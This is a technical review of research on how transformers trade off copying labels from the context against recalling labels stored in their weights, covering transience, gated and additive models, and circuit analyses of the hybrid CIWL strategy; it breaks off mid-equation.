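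Label noise can favour either strategy. Suppose there are two labels, and each appearance of an item has the wrong one with probability $p = 0.1$. If the errors in the context and in the query's label are independent, always giving the item's usual label is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while copying the label from the context is wrong $2p(1-p) = 18$ per cent of the time. If the same error affects both, copying is never wrong, while giving the usual label is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

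### Comparing the gate with a transformer

Bryan Chan and colleagues compared these predictions with the behaviour of a two-layer transformer. Five common classes supplied 90 per cent of the queries, and five rare classes supplied the rest. The context contained a single pair, and in 90 per cent of the sequences it came from the query's class. Training sets ranged from 64 examples to about a million. To estimate how well each predictor could do, the researchers trained two more transformers, one only on sequences with a useful context and the other only on sequences without one. In the conflict trials, they gave each class in the context the label of another class.

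On smaller training sets, the transformer learned to follow the context on these trials. On larger ones, it learned to rely on stored labels. On sets in between, it used stored labels for common classes and the context for rare ones, as the Zipfian experiments had suggested. The change came at roughly the point where the transformer trained without useful contexts became as accurate as the one trained with them. When the researchers made the items noisier, memorising never became as accurate as copying, and the transformer kept following the context.

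The results on Omniglot contradicted a prediction of the gated model. With the noisiest images, the transformer trained without useful contexts never overtook the one trained with them, so the gated model predicts that the main transformer should have kept its ICL. Instead, the main transformer lost it as the training set grew. The estimates are also imperfect, because a transformer trained only on useful contexts may still memorise. When only one of the four pairs in the context was relevant, that transformer showed no ICL.

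The researchers also trained the gated model, with a small network as the gate, and the gate moved towards $g$ as $g$ became more accurate. This shows that ordinary training can produce a working gate if the designer provides a place for one, but not that a transformer develops one. A GRU, a recurrent network without attention, followed the same general trends in their experiments, although recurrent networks never learned from the context in Stephanie Chan and colleagues' experiments, which used longer contexts. The gated model has separate predictors by design, while a GRU passes everything through one hidden state. If both behave like the transformer, that similarity cannot show which of them the transformer resembles internally.

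Attention patterns are closer to evidence about mechanism. On conflict trials, the first layer of a transformer trained on 1,024 examples attended to the label in the context, while the first layer of one trained on about a million examples attended to the query. But this difference is between two separately trained networks, and a gate would have to produce it within one network, depending on the query.

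### Teaching a language model where people live

Bryan Chan and colleagues then tested whether newly memorized answers could override the context in Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions whose answers were cities, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?" Half the names and cities were real and half were invented strings. Afterwards the model answered six of the eight correctly.

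Each question in the conflict trials followed a false statement that the person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model answered "Kjheergg" four times, the memorised city twice, and "Kxxh" and "Kjee" once each.

The model treated the eight names so differently that an average would be misleading. For Kaitlyn, the reported log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 0.89 for the memorised Kingston and 0.08 for Kjheergg. For Liz, Kjheergg had a probability of 0.93 and the memorised London about one in 90 million. Fine-tuning had made London about 600 times more likely than in the original model, but still far too unlikely to affect the answer.

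The unexpected strings make it possible to test the gate. "Kxxh" had a probability of 0.64. Without the false statement, the fine-tuned model gave the memorised answer for that name a probability of 0.77, leaving at most 0.23 for "Kxxh". With the statement, the original model gave "Kxxh" a probability of almost zero, so no mixture of these two distributions could reach 0.64.

The model could still be using a gate. It produces an unfamiliar name several tokens at a time, so it could switch sources partway through. Fine-tuning may also have damaged its ability to copy, in which case the original model would not reliably show what the context alone would support. "Kjee" looks like a failed copy of "Kjheergg", and the memorised answer for that person, "Warsaw", had a probability below one in a million. Testing the fine-tuned model on names it had not memorised would show whether its copying had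 become worse in general.

When the false statement named England instead of a city, all but one of the responses were "London". For most of these people, London did not appear in the prompt and was not the memorised answer. The model must have combined the country in the context with stored knowledge about its cities. A gate that only chooses between copying a label from the context and retrieving the label stored for the person could not produce this answer.

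### The same trade-off without a gate

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found a sharp trade-off between memorising labels and copying them from the context in a network with one attention layer and an MLP. Each item had one of two labels, and the context always included the query's item among its 100 item-label pairs. The network memorised the labels when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 items, and copied them from the context when it contained far more. Near that threshold, networks with different random starting weights almost always did one or the other.

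This looks like a choice between two strategies, but Nguyen and Reddy reproduced it with a simplified model that only adds logits:

$$P(\text{label} = +1) = \sigma(z_{\text{MLP}} + z_{\text{ATT}}).$$

The MLP computes $z_{\text{MLP}}$ from the query alone, the attention head computes $z_{\text{ATT}}$ from the context, and $\sigma$ is the two-label version of the softmax. The model has no mechanism for choosing between them, but they affect each other during training because both are trained on the same error. Early in training, copying improves at a rate proportional to the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 before the MLP has learned anything. It falls to 0.01 once the MLP gives the right label a probability of 0.99, and copying then improves 50 times more slowly. If the MLP memorises the items soon enough, copying never develops. With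 more items, memorising takes longer and copying develops first.

Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the two parts were independent, then confirmed the model's predictions in the full network. Their account has two separable circuits, like the gated model, but the only arbitration is adding their outputs. Their task has only two labels, so there is no third answer that could distinguish adding logits from averaging probabilities.

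Addition could also explain why Bryan Chan and colleagues' transformer treated common and rare classes differently. If the context always added the same amount to the logit of the label it contained, that amount could outweigh the weak stored association of a rare class but not the strong one of a common class.

The trade-off doesn't require two circuits, because one set of components could draw on both the context and stored labels and learn to rely on whichever reduces its errors soonest. Any system that learns this way will use the context when labels are hard to memorise and the context is reliable, and stored labels when the reverse is true.

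Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, write a transformer's prediction as a combination of a "weights component" and a "context component". They state that the division is for analysis only and is not physical, so it does not settle whether the network has competing routes either. In their task, each image has six properties, such as the object's colour and shape, and the examples in the context reveal which property the labels refer to. The network needs its weights to recognise the properties and the context to pick the relevant one. Neither source supplies an answer alone, so there are no competing answers for a gate to choose between.

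Patching could test for a gate in a transformer that follows its weights for common classes and the context for rare ones. If a gate exists, some component's state should differ between the two kinds of query. Copying that state from a trial with a rare class into a trial with a common class should make the network follow the context, while leaving the common class's stored label intact elsewhere in the network. If the network only adds logits, no such component exists, and an experimenter could reverse the answer only by weakening the stored association or strengthening the context's contribution.

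## In-context learning that appears and then fades

A network can change its strategy during training even if the data stay the same. In 2023, Singh, Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning (ICL) can appear, peak and then fade while the training loss is still falling, even though ICL solves every training sequence. They call this transience.

Singh, Chan and colleagues used the Omniglot task of the previous section, with 1,600 characters, 20 drawings of each, and only bursty sequences, so the network could solve every sequence by copying or by memorising. The transformer had 12 layers and represented each token as a vector of 64 numbers. They trained for up to 50 million steps and ran each experiment with two random seeds. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before ICL reached its peak under these settings.

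Accuracy on the ICL test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) test slowly increased. The network already labelled the training sequences with 100 per cent accuracy, so further reductions in loss came from higher probabilities for the correct labels. (A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.010, and 0.999 gives 0.001.)

The network almost never saw the same sequence twice. At 32 sequences a step, 50 million steps amount to 1.6 billion sequences, out of more than $10^{27}$ possible ones. But each of the 32,000 drawings was the query about 50,000 times, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise its label.

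Stephanie Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade when some training sequences were not bursty. That is easier to explain, because those sequences require memorising. Here the network stopped copying even though copying always worked.

### What speeds up or delays the decline

Depth had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network had a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one, and ICL declined at similar rates at all depths.

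The number of characters mattered more. With more characters, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. Increasing the number of drawings per character from 10 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Singh, Chan and colleagues then compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings per character, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings per character. ICL was stronger and lasted longer with more characters, perhaps because each character appears less often.

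Making some characters much more common than others had a similar effect if the skew was not too strong. With a Zipf exponent of 1, ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly. With an exponent of 2, it never appeared. To test whether the effect was specific to images, the researchers replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. ICL developed from only some random initialisations, but whenever it did, it faded, and sooner than with the drawings.

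L2 regularisation changed the outcome most. It adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, so training favours small weights. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the decline of ICL slowed and then stopped, at least for the length of training. Accuracy on the IWL test, rather than ICL accuracy, then rose and fell. The researchers conclude that copying needs smaller weights than memorising.

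Raising the penalty coefficient above 0.0001, however, made ICL fade again, and accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero. ICL can therefore fade without measurable IWL to replace it, at least when the penalty is too strong.

### Evidence for competition between circuits

Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that ICL fades because its circuit competes with the IWL circuit for space in the residual stream. If so, widening the stream should reduce the competition. In wider networks, ICL did peak higher and decline more slowly.

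To test whether greater width simply makes copying easier, the researchers trained some networks only on sequences that required ICL and others only on sequences that required IWL. Width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. If the two strategies competed only on learning speed, faster memorising should have made wide networks lose ICL sooner. They lost it later, which supports the idea that the strategies interfere less when the network has more capacity.

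The experiment provides limited support. If narrow networks already copied almost perfectly on the ICL-only sequences, wider networks had little room to do better on them. Widening the residual stream also enlarges the matrices that read from it and write to it, so the experiment changed more than the space in the stream.

The researchers also applied weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but lasted longer when they applied it to the MLPs or to the image network, which turns drawings into vectors. They interpret this as further evidence of competition, since earlier work had located stored associations in the MLPs. But weight decay on the MLPs could preserve ICL by slowing memorisation, even if the two circuits shared no space. The image network is also an odd place for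 the memorising circuit, because both strategies need that network to recognise the characters.

The weakest part of the evidence is the test of in-weights learning, on which accuracy rose very little. The correct label was always in the context during training but never in this test. A network that used its weights to choose among the labels in the context, a strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), would therefore score badly however well it had memorised the correct labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later found that CIWL replaces in-context learning.

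Singh, Chan and colleagues tried two other tests, using a fixed image network to speed up training. In the first, they put the correct label into the context next to the wrong character, and accuracy started to rise earlier than on the original IWL test. The second used conflict trials with two swapped labels. Networks trained on 1,600 characters never followed the context on more than half of these trials. Networks trained on 12,800 characters did so for a while, then stopped before their accuracy on the ordinary ICL test had declined, as one would expect if stored associations grew stronger while copying still worked.

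### Two parts that learn at different rates

Nguyen and Reddy explain transience without any competition for space, using their simplified model, which adds the logits of a memorising MLP and a copying attention head. Two numbers describe the copying. The first, $\beta$, is how strongly the query attends to the matching item, and the second, $w$, is how much the copied label contributes to the logit. Early in training, with $N$ pairs in the context, they change at the rates

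$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$, which lies between 0 and 1, is another summary of the MLP's outputs. Growth in $w$ speeds up growth in $\beta$, and growth in $\beta$ speeds up the growth of both. Copying therefore improves very slowly at first and then abruptly.

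If the MLP memorises nothing and $w$ starts at zero, the time until ICL appears is about

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the initial value of $\beta$, assumed to be small. A network that starts at $-0.5$ needs 2.7 times as long as one that starts at $0.5$. The model therefore predicts that the time should be proportional to $N$ and that a few networks should take much longer than the rest. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed both predictions in the full network, with about 100 random initialisations for each context length.

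Another prediction tests more directly whether the two parts are independent. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone, without context, and found that the time to memorise $K$ items grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The network should switch from memorising to copying at the $K$ where both take equally long to learn. The time to learn copying is proportional to $N$, so this $K$ should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41. This agreement would be surprising if attention greatly altered how the MLP memorised.

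Nguyen and Reddy also predicted that copying would often fail to develop if every context contained equal numbers of the two labels. Normally the numbers differ by chance. If 55 of 100 items have the label +1, the query, which is one of the 100, has that label with a probability of 0.55. This slight imbalance pushes $w$ in the right direction before the head can find the matching item. When they balanced the labels, far fewer networks learned to copy.

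### Why copying fades in this model

Once the network copies well, the loss is small and memorising slows down greatly, but it does not stop. If training penalises $w$ with strength $\lambda$, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3 e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}.$$

The quantity $c_3$ is about 1 before the MLP has memorised anything and falls towards 0 as it memorises. The first term favours a large $w$ and the second penalises it, and they balance where $w e^{w} = c_3/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $c_3 = 1$, $w$ is about 5.2, and the copied label alone would give the right answer a probability of 0.995. When $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001, $w$ is about 0.57 and the probability is 0.64. At $c_3 = 0.00001$, $w$ is about 0.01, and copying has practically disappeared because the MLP now reduces the error instead and nothing offsets the penalty on copying.

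The same reasoning shows why an IWL test can miss stored knowledge. When the query's item is absent from the context, the head attends to some other item and copies its label, which is wrong half the time. If $w$ is 4.6, the loss is about 0.01 on the ICL test but about 2.3 on the IWL test, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Nguyen and Reddy found this relation between the two losses in the full network. If the MLP had already learned to favour the right label by two logits, the head's 4.6 would still outweigh it whenever the copied label was wrong. Accuracy would then stay at chance, 50 per cent, even though the MLP had memorised a good deal.

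In this model, copying fades only if it is penalised. Without a penalty, $w$ keeps growing. Nguyen and Reddy also reproduced transience in the full network by regularising the attention head more heavily than the MLP. But Singh, Chan and colleagues saw ICL fade without regularisation. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of regularisation are hard to trace through a larger network. This may explain why a general penalty preserved ICL in one case, but it does not explain why ICL faded without a penalty.

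Singh, Chan and colleagues propose a different reason for the fading. Attention is never perfectly selective, so a copied label always comes mixed with a little of the other labels, and memorising could eventually achieve a lower loss. This may matter more with Omniglot, where the query is usually a different drawing from those in the context, than in Nguyen and Reddy's task, where the query is an exact copy of an item in the context.

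Nguyen and Reddy's results are strong evidence that the two parts learn largely independently, but weaker evidence that they are separate routes. In the full network, the attention head adds the copied label to the query's vector, and the MLP processes the sum, so removing the MLP would destroy both abilities. The simplified model avoids this dependence by letting the head bypass the MLP, but Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive that model from the full network.

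Limited capacity may still matter in other settings. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds in the diversity of the training data. The first depends on how quickly the model learns each strategy, because more diverse data slow memorising but hardly affect how quickly a generalising circuit forms. With two thresholds, the same two strategies can appear to compete on speed in some settings and for limited capacity in others.

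### When the stored answer comes first

If networks learn the easier strategy first, making memorising easier should reverse the order. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, tested this with a four-layer transformer on two tasks.

In one task, the network had to predict a point on the curve $A\sin(x+\phi)$ from ten example points. The amplitude $A$ and phase $\phi$ changed gradually from one training step to the next, so the network could also store a typical curve in its weights. In the other task, each Omniglot character had one of two labels, and the context contained two labelled characters, one of which was the same character as the query. The researchers varied how often the labels in the context were correct and how often a character's true label changed during training.

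For the conflict trials, they drew a new curve or a new set of labels and measured the network's error relative to the answer from the context, $E_{\text{ICL}}$, and relative to the answer from training, $E_{\text{IWL}}$. Their score for preferring the context was

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the network relied completely on the context, and a score of 0 means it relied on its weights. On Omniglot with labels that never changed, the score started high and gradually fell. On the sine curves, it started low and rose later in training.

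Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn, which they measured as the total loss a network accumulates over training when the data favour only that strategy. Copying was easier to learn on Omniglot, where memorising means learning 1,623 separate labels. On the sine curves, memorising was easier because the network needs to store only one curve, whereas using the context requires fitting a curve to the examples.

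They then reduced the Omniglot set to 100 characters. The network started with a score below 0.2 and later switched to using the context. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two tasks, because the researchers changed only the number of characters. However, it does not exactly reverse the earlier fading. In this experiment, 5 per cent of the labels in the context were wrong and the true labels occasionally changed. Under those conditions, the network trained on all 1,623 characters relied more on the context throughout.

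The falling learning rate may also explain the later switch to the context, and is a simpler explanation than the slow development of copying. Each character's label changed about once every 2,000 steps, so the network had to keep updating what it had memorised. As the learning rate fell during training, these updates would have become slower and the memorised labels less reliable.

The sine task has a similar complication, because the rule that makes curves change gradually also keeps them close to the average curve. At the setting where Ku and colleagues saw the delayed switch, the phase typically differed from its average by about 0.6 radians, compared with 1.8 if they had drawn it afresh at each step. A single stored curve was therefore a fairly good answer from the start.

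When the labels in the context were always correct, the Omniglot networks kept their ICL even if the true labels never changed. This seems to contradict the fading that Singh, Chan and colleagues found, but Ku and colleagues trained for only 50,000 steps, on about 6.4 million sequences. The longest runs of the earlier experiment used 250 times as many sequences, so ICL might have faded with more training.

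Ku and colleagues describe their account as an analysis of the problem a network solves, and make no claim about its mechanism. Their score could not support such a claim, because it can be the same for a network that blends the answers from context and weights and one that chooses between them. Suppose the context supports an answer of 1 and the weights support −1. A network that always answers 0 has a squared error of 1 relative to each answer, and one that alternates between 1 and −1 has an average squared error of 2 relative to each, but both score 0.5. The separate errors would distinguish the two networks, and a task with continuous answers is well suited to this comparison.

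### Transience in linear regression

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which both strategies use the context. Each sequence contained 16 inputs of eight numbers, each followed by an output. Each sequence also had a task, a hidden list of eight weights, and each output was the weighted sum of the input's numbers plus some noise. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

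One solution, ridge regression, estimates the task from the examples in the context alone and works equally well for new tasks. The other compares the examples with the $M$ memorised tasks and averages those tasks according to how well they fit:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_m$ is the total squared error of task $t_m$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$ is the variance of the noise. If one task's error is larger than another's by 1, its weight is about 55 times smaller. This solution stores tasks in the weights and needs the context to choose among them.

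The transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, with the lowest point after about 2,600 of the 150,000 steps for 16 tasks and about 14,700 for 128. The transformers trained on 362 or more tasks stayed close to ridge regression.

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Ridge regression is simpler than memorising many tasks but less accurate on the tasks used in training. In a Bayesian analysis with $n$ examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of ridge regression is approximately

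$$\Delta\lambda \ln n - n\,\Delta\ell,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is its additional loss and $\Delta\lambda$ is the additional complexity of the memorising solution. Because $n$ grows faster than its logarithm, accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 20 and $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01, ridge regression is favoured up to about 20,000 examples. If $\Delta\ell$ is only 0.001, it is favoured up to about 250,000. More tasks make ridge regression more nearly optimal, so the change should come later, as it did.

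Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of the trained networks and found that the memorising solution became more complex than ridge regression at around the number of tasks where transience began. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the formula implies that every network should eventually memorise, however many tasks there are. They could not establish why networks trained on 362 or more tasks did not. The explanations they consider include limited capacity and insufficient training.

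They used no weight decay, so transience does not always require a penalty on the earlier solution. Training still favoured replacing that solution in their networks because memorising gave a lower loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying could reduce the loss almost to zero, so only the penalty favoured a change.

### Crossing curves and the number of circuits

When one accuracy curve falls while another rises, the network has changed how it solves the task. In experiments by Singh, Chan and colleagues, in-context and in-weights learning both improved at first, but then in-context learning declined while in-weights learning kept improving. This reversal is evidence against a single quantity underlying both abilities, but not against a single circuit producing both.

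Suppose a single unit adds two signals, the label copied from the context multiplied by $a$ and the label associated with the character multiplied by $b$. If training changes $a$ from 5 to 0 and $b$ from 0 to 5, ICL fades and IWL replaces it. The curves cross just as they would if one circuit had decayed and another had grown, but removing the unit at any time would destroy whichever ability the network had. The MLP in Nguyen and Reddy's full network could work this way, since it receives both the query and the copied label.

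*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on three kinds of task as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. The weight on each predictor depends on its loss and complexity, and shifts during training. With three adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It did so without using the transformers' internal weights, so the result does not settle whether the transformers contain two competing routes.

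One of the three tasks was a version of Nguyen and Reddy's, in which a model that adds logits had also fitted the networks' behaviour. Because both descriptions fit, it remains unclear how a transformer combines the two sources. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes only the outputs, so it would fit equally well whether the transformer had two circuits or one that training gradually altered.

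An experimenter could learn more by intervening on saved copies of the network from before and after the decline. If the induction head still copies the right label after ICL has faded, a later component must be either not using its output or outweighing it, and strengthening that output should restore ICL. If the head no longer finds the matching character, the copying circuit itself has changed, and the strategy that replaced it may now use its old parts.

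## The swapped-label test and the circuits behind it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, then compared its parts before and after in-context learning (ICL) faded. They found that the network switched from copying to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), rather than to pure memorising. CIWL is the hybrid strategy that uses a stored association to choose among the labels in the context. Copying and CIWL used the same second layer.

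The network trained on the enlarged Omniglot set of 12,800 classes, each with 20 drawings and one fixed label. Each sequence contained two character-label pairs and a query, and one pair always came from the query's class.

### Four tests on one example

Suppose training always labels X as 24, Y as 25 and Z as 37. In an ordinary training sequence, such as X 24 Y 25 X, every strategy gives the answer 24. The researchers used four tests to distinguish the strategies. The table shows the answer each strategy would give for a final X.

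| Test | Sequence | Copying (ICL) | Hybrid (CIWL) | Pure in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0 Y 1 X | 0 | 0 or 1 | 24 |
| IWL | Y 25 Z 37 X | 25 or 37 | 25 or 37 | 24 |
| CIWL | Y 24 Z 37 X | 24 or 37 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | X 25 Y 24 X | 25 | 24 | 24 |

Where the table gives two labels, the strategy gives no basis for choosing between them. The Flip test is the conflict trial from the beginning of this report. Its score is the share of trials on which the network ranks 25 above 24, so pure copying would score 100 per cent and the hybrid 0.

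For the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, the researchers compared only the two labels in the context, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For the in-weights learning (IWL) test, where the right label is not in the context, they counted all 12,800 labels as possible answers, so guessing would be right about 0.008 per cent of the time.

### From copying to the hybrid

The Flip score started at 50 per cent, because an untrained network can only guess. It rose as the network learned to copy, and after about 3 million training sequences the network mostly followed the context. Over the next 17 million sequences, the score fell through 50 per cent and approached 0. For most of this time, the network scored above chance on both the ICL and CIWL tests, so it could still copy when its weights didn't favour a different label. Eventually its ICL score fell too, and it answered 98.7 per cent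 of CIWL trials correctly.

The score is therefore 50 per cent at two points in training, for different reasons. At the start, the ICL and CIWL scores are also 50 per cent, and the network has not yet learned anything. At the later crossing, both of those scores are higher, and the two strategies are balanced.

The Flip test can't distinguish the hybrid from pure in-weights learning, but the IWL and CIWL tests can. In both tests, the context contains no other drawing of X, and the only important difference between them is whether the context contains the label 24. The trained network almost always chose 24 when it was in the context, but gave the right label on only 0.08 per cent of trials when it was missing. The network had stored the link between X and 24 but could hardly use it unless the context supplied the label.

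The two tests are scored differently, which could produce a similar gap without any hybrid. Suppose a weak stored association ranks the right label above any given wrong one 98.7 per cent of the time. It would score 98.7 per cent against a single alternative, but among 12,800 labels about 170 wrong ones would rank above the right one, which would rarely come first. The researchers ruled this out with a run 16 times as long, in which they scored the CIWL test against all 12,800 labels too. CIWL accuracy still saturated, while IWL accuracy stayed close to zero.

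Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, attributes low IWL scores to the right label always being in the context during training. Some networks still develop pure in-weights learning under this condition. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), transformers trained on the same kind of Omniglot sequences, but with eight pairs instead of two, improved on the IWL test as ICL declined. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also saw more pure in-weights learning when they added MLPs to their network and trained it on few classes with few drawings each.

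### How the hybrid finds its label

A network could carry out CIWL with two separable circuits, one favouring every label in the context and the other favouring the label learned in training. Or it could use the stored association to direct its attention and then copy the label at that position, combining the context and the weights in a single attention step.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found the second arrangement. At the end of training, the second-layer heads attended from the final X mostly to the label 24, no matter which character was next to it. To test whether the heads also copied the label, they left one head active at a time and manually set how much it attended to each of the two labels. The more the head attended to a label, the more the output favoured that label.

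These heads implement skip-trigrams, which use an earlier token and the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues gave the example "keep … in mind". Here the earlier token is 24, the current token is X, and the predicted next token is 24.

The network also has a table of associations on the direct path from embedding to unembedding, but the table contributes little. The network scored 96.7 per cent on the CIWL test with the table removed, and 62.5 per cent with all attention heads removed, which left only the table. Since the table can work without context, it may account for the small amount of pure in-weights learning.

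A skip-trigram needs only one attention layer, and a one-layer network learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer one. Yet the two-layer network depended heavily on its first layer, which can affect the output directly or through the queries, keys and values (the vectors containing the information a head passes on) of a second-layer head. The researchers removed these contributions one at a time.

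| First-layer contribution removed | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Directly to the output | 98.5% |
| To second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| To second-layer values | 59.3% |
| To second-layer keys | 57.5% |

Removing the first layer's contribution to keys or values reduced accuracy almost to chance, which was 50 per cent. The second-layer heads therefore depended on the first layer both to find the right label and to copy it. An induction head depends on the first layer for its keys in the same way, which suggests that the hybrid reused parts of the copying circuit.

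### Exchanging layers between saved copies

To find out which parts had changed, the researchers combined halves of the network from different points in training. They first replaced the second layer and unembedding in every earlier copy with those from the end of training, when the network used the hybrid. Except for copies from a short initial period, each altered copy behaved as it had before the change. Copies that had followed the context still did, even though their new second layer came from a network that no longer followed it.

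They then did the reverse, keeping the embedding and first layer from one point in training while the rest of the network advanced through training. The network's behaviour stayed as it was at that point, so the shift from copying to the hybrid must come from changes in the first half of the network.

While the network copied, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the character before it, as previous-token heads do. Later, first-layer heads attended from each label to itself.

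The researchers suspect that these heads learned to translate a label into a description of its typical character. In the sequence X 25 Y 24 X, a previous-token head puts a trace of X at 25 and a trace of Y at 24. A head that attends to the label itself would put a description of a typical Y at 25 and of a typical X at 24. In either case, the second layer attends to the label whose position contains something like X and copies it, so the answer is 25 with the first kind of head and 24 with the second. This would explain why the second layer hardly needs to change, but the researchers could not verify the translation directly.

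A simplified calculation shows how such a network would behave between the two extremes. Let $p$ be the share of the first layer's contribution at each label that comes from the preceding character, and $1-p$ the share that describes the label's typical character. Suppose that a full match with the query adds 10 to the score that determines attention. On the Flip test, the score is $10p$ for 25 and $10(1-p)$ for 24. The share of attention that goes to 25 is then

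$$\frac{e^{10p}}{e^{10p}+e^{10(1-p)}}.$$

The same reasoning gives the attention to the right label on the other two tests.

| $p$ | ICL test | CIWL test | Flip test (attention to 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As $p$ falls, the Flip score drops quickly while the ICL and CIWL scores both stay high, much as they did in the real network. One circuit with one changing quantity is enough to produce this pattern. The network resolves the conflict in the second layer's attention, before it has copied either label, so it never produces two complete answers and then selects one.

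The real network has eight first-layer heads, and different heads may contribute to the two strategies. In one run, three heads provided most of the previous-token attention. Removing them from checkpoints saved near the peak of ICL reduced the ICL score to chance. In another experiment, the researchers blocked previous-token attention in all first-layer heads throughout training. The network never learned to copy, but CIWL developed almost as usual.

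The beginning of the copying circuit can therefore be separated from the hybrid. To test the reverse, an experimenter could take a model saved when both abilities were present and prevent its first-layer heads from attending to the labels themselves. If CIWL disappeared and ICL survived, each strategy would have its own first-layer part. The routes would still not be fully separate, because damage to the second layer would affect both.

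### How the hybrid helps copying to develop

Sharing the second layer may also explain why the network learns to copy at all, given that it later stops. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels changed from one context to the next, so that only copying worked. This network spent a long time guessing between the two labels in the context, whereas networks trained on fixed labels learned to copy quite quickly, even though copying was not their only solution.

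The researchers then gave a new network the second-layer and unembedding weights from the end of an ordinary run, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on the same copying-only sequences. This network quickly learned to copy, even though the frozen weights came from a network that had stopped copying.

Singh had earlier found a likely reason in a smaller copying task. An induction head must place a trace of the preceding character at each label, match the query with that trace, and copy the label to the output. As in Reddy's network, the error hardly falls until all three abilities have begun to develop. Singh supplied some of them ready-made and trained the rest. The sudden improvement that marks the circuit's formation normally came after about 200,000 steps. With the first layer's work supplied, it came after about 75,000, and when the network only had to learn to copy labels,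 it improved smoothly from the start. A second layer from a network that uses the hybrid can already match and copy, so only the first layer still has to learn its part.

The ordinary run had gone through a period of copying, however, and its second layer might have kept traces of that. To avoid this, the researchers trained a network only on sequences like those of the CIWL test, in which copying the label of a matching character was never possible. They then transplanted its second layer and unembedding, taken from different stages of training, into a new network. The new network developed copying only when the weights came from between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the earlier training.

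The window suggests that the hybrid helps copying develop, but only for a limited time. Later in training on CIWL sequences alone, the second layer probably becomes too specialised. The transplant included the unembedding, so some of the benefit may have come from outputting labels better. That can't be the whole explanation, because a late unembedding should also output labels well, yet the late transplants failed.

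The researchers also saved the whole network at different points during training on CIWL sequences, then continued training each saved version on ordinary sequences. Versions saved early learned to copy for a while and then returned to the hybrid. Versions saved later never learned to copy. Once the hybrid works well, there is little error left for copying to reduce.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". CIWL helps copying by developing a second layer that both can use, and later displaces copying in the first layer. CIWL does not need copying in return, since it developed even when the researchers prevented copying. To test whether copying appears only because some heads happen to start out close to it, they also removed the three previous-token heads from the start of training. Copying still appeared, slightly later, using other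 heads.

### A loss with shared and competing parts

The researchers summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model. It has four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which training must bring to their correct values $a^*$, $b^*$, $c^*$ and $d^*$. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer's matching and copying. The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's part in ICL, and $d$ for its part in CIWL. The loss is

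$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 \\
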